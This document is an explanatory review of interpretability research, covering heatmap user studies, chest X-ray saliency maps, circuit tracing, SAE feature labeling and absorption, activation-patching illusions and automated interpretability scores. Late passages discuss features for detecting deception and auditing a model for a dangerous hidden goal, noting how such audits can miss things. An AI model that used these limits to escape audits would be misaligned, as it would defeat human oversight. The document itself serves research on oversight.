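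The image that activates a unit most reveals little about how the unit responds to other images. For example, two units could both have their highest activation, 1, on the same synthetic image and their lowest, 0, on the same gray square, but have activations of 0.9 and 0.1 on a photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the synthetic image and the gray square could not tell the units apart.

*Don't trust your eyes* proves that for neural networks in general, no way of reading these two images can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint, 0.5 in this example. People may still predict many real units quite well, because the proof only rules out a guarantee. People with access to a network can also manipulate its feature visualizations while barely changing its behavior on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses,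 not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

### Heatmaps and training examples

Photographs have also compared well with heatmaps. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier had labeled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training photographs from the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being judged.

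On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accepting every label above a fixed confidence level gave an accuracy of 80.8%. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heatmaps reached as much as 88.8%. Training examples also improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points over the confidence score alone.

The heatmaps helped here, but perhaps not by explaining the classifier. One of the three kinds came from a separate program that marks the most prominent object in any photograph, so it contained no information about the classifier's reasoning. People who used it still did 6 to 8 points better than the classifier alone, in the same range as those who used Grad-CAM. These heatmaps may have directed people's attention to the object. They also made people more inclined to reject labels, which helped whenever the classifier was wrong.

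The result changed when the photographs showed 120 breeds of dog. People given the confidence score, with or without a heatmap, did worse than the classifier alone (76.5% against 81.1%), while those given training examples reached 82.9%. Most people know what a teapot looks like, so they can correct a classifier that mislabels one, but they can't do this for an unfamiliar breed. Heatmaps typically marked a large part of the dog without showing what distinguished its breed.

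Training examples could also mislead people. The researchers also tested images they had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. For altered photographs of dogs, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and people tended to accept the wrong label. Over all the dog images, altered and unaltered, people's accuracy was 57.2% with training examples, 60.6% with Grad-CAM and 61.7% with the confidence score alone. Over all the ImageNet images, training examples were best, at 76.1%. The classifier got two thirds of the images in both sets wrong, so these totals do not represent normal use.

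Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw training examples were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. The groups are too small to measure the gap precisely, but expertise evidently did not make the heatmaps more helpful than the examples.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether common scores for how well a heatmap locates an object predict how useful the map is. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 and usually close to zero, in line with *HIVE*. A researcher who chooses the method with the best score therefore has little reason to expect it to help users more.

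### Experts who can check what the map marks

Heatmaps have helped experts find small abnormalities in images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 American radiologists to examine 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. The radiologists were randomly assigned to see either an AI's score for how likely a lesion was or the same score with a heatmap.

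Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on X-rays with lesions and the accuracy on those without, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues cite this gain of 4.7 percentage points in defense of such explanations. The confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points, so the benefit is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

Radiologists with and without heatmaps both detected 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free X-rays without heatmaps and about 77% with them. The heatmaps may have helped them dismiss a suspicion by showing that the AI had reacted to something harmless, or may just have made them more willing to accept a reassuring score.

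What they did with the AI's advice suggests that trust played a part:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists: correct predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Factory workers: correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |

In Senoner and colleagues' study, factory workers with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI's correct predictions and to overrule its wrong ones, but radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps. The paper gives no significance test for that drop, and the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the X-rays, so the drop could easily depend on the particular images. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless write that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong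 predictions as well as follow correct ones, and Hatherley and colleagues repeat this as an explanation of the radiologists' improvement.

If both differences among the radiologists are real, the heatmaps made them trust the AI more whether or not it was right. This increased their share of correct decisions overall because the AI was usually right. With the same differences, heatmaps would increase that share for any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. However, the extra mistakes might include missed lesions, which are more serious than false alarms.

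The study of factory workers is better evidence that a heatmap can expose errors. At a Siemens plant in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of defects they found from 82% to 93%. Here too, the AI was wrong on only about five images. But people recruited online, with no experience of the work, improved by a similar 6.3 points.

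The factory task suited heatmaps unusually well. Workers had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were inspecting, and the heatmap marked places where the two seemed to differ. If it marked a spot where a component seemed to be missing, a worker could look there and check. Participants in Chu and colleagues' study had no such check, because knowing that a model used someone's eyes to estimate their age doesn't reveal how old they are. In both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments, the heatmap could help just by showing people where to look, even if it wasn't faithful to the model.

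Seeing bad advice may also make explanations less helpful. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps added only 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy with a standard model. Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier trial found a gain of this size because participants also saw a deliberately biased model, which could have reduced their trust. They acknowledge that their own study tested only visual inspection with one kind of explanation, and that defects and lesions were more common than in ordinary work. In the wider medical literature, explanations and displays of uncertainty have had both positive and negative effects, according to the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*.

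### Can a map reveal an error at a new hospital?

A heatmap could also help find errors without a person looking at it. If wrong predictions tended to come with implausible heatmaps, software could detect those heatmaps and flag the predictions as likely mistakes. This would be most useful to hospitals adopting a model trained elsewhere, because such models often make different errors at a new site.

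Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) tested the idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, on X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health hospital in Maryland. They then tested both networks on new X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi that they treated as one site. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular condition.

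They measured a map's anatomical plausibility by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's total value inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map's total value, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1. Dividing by the area makes scores comparable across hospitals even if they frame the chest differently.

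For positive findings, the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct finding scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result is 0.5 for a useless measure and 1 for a perfect one.

| Convolutional network | Enrichment | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but enrichment did worse at all three sites and was useless at two. The researchers then built an error detector at the training hospital from the network's confidence and how consistent its answers were when they mirrored the image. Adding Grad-CAM enrichment to this detector made almost no difference. For both networks and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011.

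In Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the score of the convolutional network's detector by 0.023. At the training hospital, among findings with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat more concentrated maps as a sign of error. In Hanoi, findings with such maps were more often right.

Chapagai and colleagues suspect that much of the reversal comes from the mix of conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that maps for an enlarged heart always have an enrichment of 1.8 and maps for thickened lung lining always have 1.4. If one hospital's model is correct for 30% of the enlarged hearts it reports and 50% of the thickened linings, findings with higher enrichment will be wrong more often. If another hospital's model is correct for 70% of the enlarged hearts and 30% of the thickened linings, they will be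 right more often. Yet within each condition, enrichment can't help predict errors at either hospital, because it never varies. The real data fit this pattern fairly well, since enrichment predicted errors only about as well as chance within individual conditions at both the training hospital and Hanoi.

Wrong findings usually had plausible maps because the evidence for them, like the evidence for correct findings, is usually in the chest. In this convolutional network, the full map behind Grad-CAM, including its negative values, adds up to the class score apart from a constant and a scaling factor, so a confident false alarm requires strong evidence somewhere in the image. The transformer has a different structure, but enrichment was no more useful for it. Maps from both networks passed a randomization test but were still not good at exposing errors.

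The study evaluated the maps but did not test readers. Enrichment is a coarse measure because a map that marks the wrong lung can score as high as one that marks the right lung, a difference a radiologist might notice. The maps did contain errors that a reader could notice. Among 520 findings that radiologists had also located at Stanford, the brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct region 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own marks.

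In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers refitted the detector with labeled cases from each site. Enrichment still did not help identify false alarms, but it improved the detection of missed conditions by up to 0.052. A hospital would need its own labeled X-rays to get this benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think the hospital would do better to use those X-rays to adjust the model's thresholds. At Stanford, the convolutional network with its original threshold detected less than 1% of the cases of fluid in the lungs, even though it still ranked X-rays with the condition well above most others.

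## How inspection by eye can mislead mechanistic interpretability

The researchers in those studies knew the right diagnosis, or how the unit responded, so they could check people's answers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network through its internal parts and how they interact. Researchers in this field rarely have a known answer to check against, and the person who labels a feature usually also decides whether the label fits.

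### From a feature's page to a circuit

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the routine in detail. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Its features imitate the computations of the model's MLP layers, which process information separately at each position in the text. The researchers use these features to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output.

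In one example, a small research model read "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continued with "DAG." To find out how, the researchers opened a page for each important feature, read the texts that activated it most, checked which words it made more likely, and wrote a label. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered, so the researchers merged the three into one group. They drew arrows from the group for each word to features that promote its first letter, and from those to a feature that promotes "DAG." Then they suppressed whole groups to see whether the rest changed as they expected from the diagram.

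Each step depends on someone's judgment. The researchers choose the prompt and how much of the graph to prune. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behavior. They also decide which features to look at, how many examples to read, and how broad a label to write. A feature that is active on "plaintiff," "verdict" and "appeal" could be about law, court reporting or disputes. Finally, they choose how to group the features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed to illustrate their claims, so the groups partly reflect those claims.

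Researchers also have to decide when to stop an analysis, and they will naturally stop when the overall picture looks clear, which may be well before it is complete. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although validation can take longer.

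### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the first part of this routine by repeating it on different texts. They ran an unmodified BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations that represent the whole sentence.

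Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, its top examples were sentences about historical events that began with a date. In the novels, they were sentences about someone taking an object out of a briefcase or pocket. Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear label.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or random ones.

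| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, as the last row shows, so they did not imagine most of the patterns. But they found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons, so there is no reason to think the model uses it for anything. A readable list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a direction to represent a concept. The patterns also differed between collections, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

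Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three sources of the illusion, including the narrow range of English in each collection. A simple classifier could tell from a sentence's activations, with high accuracy, which collection it came from. Another source is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be neighbors and share a subject. That subject need not be what the direction represents, and the sentences at the far end in another collection may share a different one.

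Some of the neighbors were very unusual sentences. The 1% of Quora questions that differed most from the rest supplied 48% of the top examples, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric accounted for 56 of them. But the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual 10%.

The third source is the annotators. One of them found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

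The same study found that some directions have a stable meaning. The researchers took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within any one collection, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs held in all four collections, but chance would have produced almost none. So a relationship found in one collection will probably fail in at least one of the others.

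Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and random directions, not SAE features. But researchers usually label SAE features the same way, from their top examples in one collection of text, so the advice to repeat the labeling on other collections still applies.

### What the top twenty leave out

A label can also fail within a single collection of text. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 snippets. A researcher reads the 20 on which it is most active, finds that they are all about DNA, and labels the feature "DNA" without reading the other 980.

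| Snippets, by strength of activation | Number | About DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 20 | 20 |
| Next strongest | 180 | 150 |
| Weakest | 800 | 130 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 |

The label fits all of the first 20 snippets but only 30% of the full 1,000. Reading further down the list would reveal this only slowly, because most of the next 180 snippets are also about DNA. A random sample of 20 from the full 1,000 would reveal it with no extra reading, because only about six of those snippets, and usually between two and ten, would be about DNA.

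How much this matters depends on what the label is for. If the feature's average strength is 8 on the DNA snippets and 1 on the others, the DNA snippets account for 2,400 of its total strength of 3,100, or 77%. The label would describe most of what the feature contributes to the model. But if someone used the feature to detect text about DNA and counted any activity as a hit, 70% of the hits would be wrong.

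Ameisen and colleagues observe that a feature's weak activations often mix unrelated concepts. When they traced how a model outputs basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, one of the features they grouped under his name was more active on the word "synergy." They included it because it was relevant to the prompt, but a reader who saw only the group's name could not have known that the feature also responded to "synergy."

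Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for arithmetic features against each feature's complete behavior, because they could run the model on every sum of two numbers below 100. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For instance, they had taken one feature to represent sums that end in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 31 + 64. They expect the problem to be much worse for something like the subtly different kinds of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

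### Silent where the concept is present

Top examples also leave out every text on which the feature is inactive. Suppose the collection in the DNA example contains 600 snippets about DNA. The feature is active on 300 of them, and a list of active examples would not show the other 300. Its recall, the share of DNA snippets on which it is active, is therefore 50%. The 30% is its precision, the share of the snippets on which it is active that are about DNA.

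Such gaps have a systematic cause in SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, a feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short," where a feature specific to that word was active instead.

The penalty on total feature strength causes this. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever it reads "short." An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. It could instead point the "short" feature halfway between the two directions. That feature alone rebuilds the activation exactly at strength √2 (about 1.41), and the "starts with S" feature can stay off. Both solutions reconstruct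 the activation equally well, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature absorbs part of the general one.

They confirmed the explanation in an artificial setting with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept switched off whenever the rarer one appeared, so it missed a fifth of the cases where its concept was present.

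In Gemma, the researchers also checked that the "short" feature performed the missing feature's function. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to "starts with S" as the main feature's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about the same amount. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter, but this effect was no longer significant once they had removed the feature's "starts with S" component.

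Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Larger dictionaries and sparser features made it more frequent. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. They chose the measure's thresholds by looking at the data, so the exact rates are less certain than the existence of the effect.

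Absorption matters most when researchers want to use a feature to detect unwanted behavior. Chanin and colleagues mention bias and deception as behaviors that a feature would have to track completely. A deception feature could have excellent top examples and still fail to activate on one kind of lie. Lan and colleagues therefore include a recall check in their proposed guidelines for auditing SAE features.

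A related fault appears only when someone compares several features, because each looks fine when viewed alone. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'." Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call the worst version of this "incoherent splitting," in which two features divide a concept such as mathematics with no discernible difference between their shares.

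Kim, Lee and colleagues note that earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred features by hand. That is 0.6% of an SAE dictionary with 16,384 features and 0.04% of one with 262,144, so even a careful manual check leaves nearly all the labels untested. The team built an interface that shows similar features side by side, and three experts tried it on an SAE with 16,384 features. A program learns from the experts' judgments and extends them to features the experts have not seen.

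### A test that agrees with the wrong story

When researchers doubt a label or a circuit, they usually intervene in the network, often with activation patching. They run the model on one input, save some of its activations, and insert them while the model processes another input. If the model then answers as though it had received the first input, the inserted activations seem to carry the relevant information.

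Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this test can succeed for the wrong reason when researchers replace the activations along a single direction. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units whose output equals its input. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always 0, but the output would include twice its value if it were active. Unit 3 copies the input and passes it to the output, so it alone produces the network's output.

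An input of 1 gives hidden units of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher patches from the second input into the first along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. Unit 1 differs by 4 between the two inputs, and unit 2 is the same for both. The patch splits the difference of 4 evenly, adding 2 to both units 1 and 2. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

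After the patch, the network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, but it does so through a pathway that it does not normally use. The patch switched on a normally idle unit, using the variation in another unit that does nothing. The researcher could therefore wrongly conclude that the network stores the input along this direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass the position of the repeated name in the sentence to later heads, and that one MLP layer in between contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used an optimization procedure to search that layer for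 a single direction that seemed to carry the position, then did the same in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference disappears on average, and above 100% the model favors the wrong name.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference |
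|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP layer looks important, but it loses most of its effect when the researchers remove the part of it that cannot affect the output. The same would happen in the three-unit network. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues consider it a faithful account of how the model represents the position. Replacing the whole MLP layer also had less effect than replacing one direction within it, which is another warning sign.

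They admit that the layer may really represent the position, in two places whose effects normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely because their results suggest that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair.

The researcher in the example ran an experiment and measured the result, so inspection alone did not cause this error. The mistake is to accept the explanation because the model did what it predicted. Interventions can also lead a researcher to wrongly dismiss a component. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases in which removing a component changes nothing because other parts of the network compensate. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring the output as probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components rank as most important.

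A new circuit can resemble an accepted one and still omit something the model needs, so comparing the two is no substitute for a test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) examined two automatic methods for finding circuits. Both found circuits that shared many components with circuits already known from interventions, but one method's circuits were less faithful. When the researchers disabled everything outside those circuits, the model's performance changed more than it did with the other method's circuits.

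### The preference for elegant algorithms

An explanation with a few clear steps is easier to recognize, remember and publish than one with dozens of overlapping rules. Researchers also tend to study tasks that people can solve with a short procedure, because they can guess the mechanism. Both tendencies bias researchers toward elegant algorithms, whether or not the network uses one.

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining several pathways, rather than by the method children learn at school. One pathway uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the sum at around 92. Together they make 95 the most likely answer. Other researchers had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics."

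Even this account can seem tidier than the evidence. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which fits the account because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The 98 alone would have made the account look stronger than it is, but Ameisen and colleagues reported both results and advised readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt."

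A simple explanation can also be true but incomplete. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento," which is good evidence for the intermediate step. But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied.

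Ameisen and colleagues measured part of what is lost when a graph is simplified. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no unexplained errors fed into the important nodes. The score fell to 0.70 at the default setting, which kept 55 nodes, and to 0.58 with 27 nodes. The published diagrams are simpler still, and Lindsey and colleagues call them "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications." They provide the fuller graphs online, so readers can see some of what the diagrams omit.

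These examples show how a preference for elegance could mislead researchers, but they don't show how often it does. The addition study is partly evidence against this worry, because researchers accepted a messy answer when they could see everything a feature did.

### Selected cases and what they can prove

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present successes from that quarter and call these examples "undoubtedly a biased sample." In the best-known example, the model had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the line, and suppressing "rabbit" led it to write a line ending in "habit." They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder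 may have lacked the right features.

They, like Ameisen and colleagues, also describe cases in which the method failed. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature marking the text after that letter, but it left out the interesting part, how the model knew that 1945 was right. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capital letters and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were unexplained errors.

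Stephen Casper, cited by Lan and colleagues, accuses the field of cherry-picking both its examples and its tasks. A large network contains an enormous number of possible circuits, so a researcher who reports the one that makes sense, without accounting for how many were searched, can arrive at a plausible explanation even when no real mechanism matches it. Researchers also often don't explain why they studied one behavior and not another.

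Researchers usually defend case studies as showing only that something exists. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as "existence proofs," and Olah and Jermyn defend striking examples in a similar way. On this view, if Claude 3.5 Haiku planned one rhyme in advance, then language models can plan, no matter how many other poems the researchers left out.

This answer works only if the selected case is itself sound, and selection makes that less likely. Suppose a team traces 100 prompts. The method gives a true and satisfying story for 20 of them and a false but equally satisfying one for 5, which makes a quarter in all. A fifth of the stories the team might publish are then false. If follow-up experiments reject four of the five false stories and none of the true ones, only one story in 21 is false. If they reject just one, it is one in six. (All these numbers are invented apart from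 the quarter.)

Much therefore depends on how demanding the experiments are. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing a case, and they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects so that they could not adjust a label to fit the result. But Ameisen and colleagues call the validation "very coarse." The researchers usually changed several features at once and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also tended to try the intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. For some connections between features, the design of the experiment guaranteed agreement with the graph, which is why Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as those from "rabbit" to "habit" and from Austin to Sacramento.

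If a case is sound, the answer to Casper covers the claims that a mechanism operated on a particular prompt and that models of this kind are capable of it. It does not cover the claim that the model usually works this way, which would require counting failures in a random sample of prompts, or the claim that the circuit is the whole explanation, since a selected pathway may be one of several. Claims about the method also need different evidence. Lindsey and colleagues believe the method revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgment and say they neither preregistered hypotheses nor made a blinded comparison.

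Existence proofs are least useful for showing that something is absent, which is what a safety audit often has to do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. The auditor uses a method that would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present method found no problems, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

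## Are numerical scores safer than inspection?

Researchers can score every feature in a dictionary, but they have time to read perhaps a hundred. Scoring also applies the same criteria to every method, however attractive its output. But features from random networks have scored about as high as features from trained ones on common metrics, and numerical tests of saliency maps have produced different rankings of the same methods depending on how researchers removed parts of the image.

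### How a language model grades a label

Many studies score features with a procedure that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. One version, called fuzzing, works like this:

1. Run the model and its SAE on a large body of text and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
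2. Show a language model 40 snippets in which the feature is active, with the active tokens highlighted, and have it write a label.
3. Take other snippets and mark some tokens in each. In some snippets, mark tokens on which the feature is active, and in the rest, tokens on which it is not.
4. Give a language model the label and the marked snippets, and ask which ones have the right tokens marked.
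5. Calculate how well its answers separate the two groups.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives typical settings of 50 active and 50 random snippets, each 32 tokens long and sent five per request. Researchers often report the chance that the grader rates a correctly marked snippet above a wrongly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader.

In a related task, detection, the grader sees the snippets without marks and judges only whether the feature is active somewhere in each one. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the," but only in mathematical writing, and its label is just "the word 'the'." This label gets an almost perfect score in fuzzing, because the correctly marked snippets have "the" marked and nearly all the others have some other word marked. In detection, the grader would accept any snippet that contains "the." If 40 of the 50 random snippets do, its accuracy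 is only (50 + 10)/100 = 60%. Paulo and colleagues warn that labels of this kind can score well on fuzzing and recommend using both tasks.

Neither task is good at finding the gaps that absorption causes. Suppose a collection of one million snippets includes 600 about DNA, and a DNA feature fails to activate on 300 of them. A random sample of 50 inactive snippets has only about a 1.5% chance of including any of those 300, so the feature can get a perfect score while missing half of the DNA snippets.

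### Similar scores for trained and random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the dead salmon to these scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They compared five versions of each model:

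| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random weights | Replaced all weights with noise of the same average and spread |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | The same, but kept the vectors that stand for tokens |
| Untrained | Used the weights from before training began |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred |

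For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Several measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also similar. A researcher therefore could not tell from an average score whether the network had learned anything.

A simple count of tokens could. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share p of its total activation that fell on each token, then the entropy of those shares:

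H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 (using base-2 logarithms). In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later features represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise this way, because their features responded to only one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to label, which helps explain their high scores.

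Entropy is informative about quality here only in combination with the fuzzing score. It was high throughout the noise control, even though the labels for those features predicted almost nothing.

The similar scores do not mean that SAEs invent patterns. Text already consists of many items that each occur rarely, and a random network can pass this structure on. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives:

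Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Only the directions change and the strengths stay the same, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that a random network can also make its input look sparser, though they leave open which effect matters more in language models. They accept that an SAE might describe a random network faithfully, since passing tokens along is a simple computation, but they object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation.

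Earlier evidence was more favorable to the scores. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. This is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found relatively low scores for random versions of their smallest models, and a narrower gap between trained and random versions of larger ones. They also cite work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not correspond to anything rare in the record of moves, so the input gives a random network less meaningful structure to pass on to the SAE.

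### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE's encoder determines which features are active on each input, and its decoder contains the features' directions. In the "frozen decoder" baseline, the directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In the "frozen encoder" baseline, the encoder's weights were random. In the "soft-frozen decoder" baseline, the directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

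Two of the tests used the features for a task. In sparse probing, a classifier must recognize a concept, such as the language of a text, from the activity of a single feature. In causal editing, researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo." The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its inhabitants speak French. For one SAE design on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

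| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), reporting that the baselines scored 0.69 against the trained SAEs' 0.72 on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability. This somewhat overstates the baselines' performance. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline did this well on both. Across two language models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

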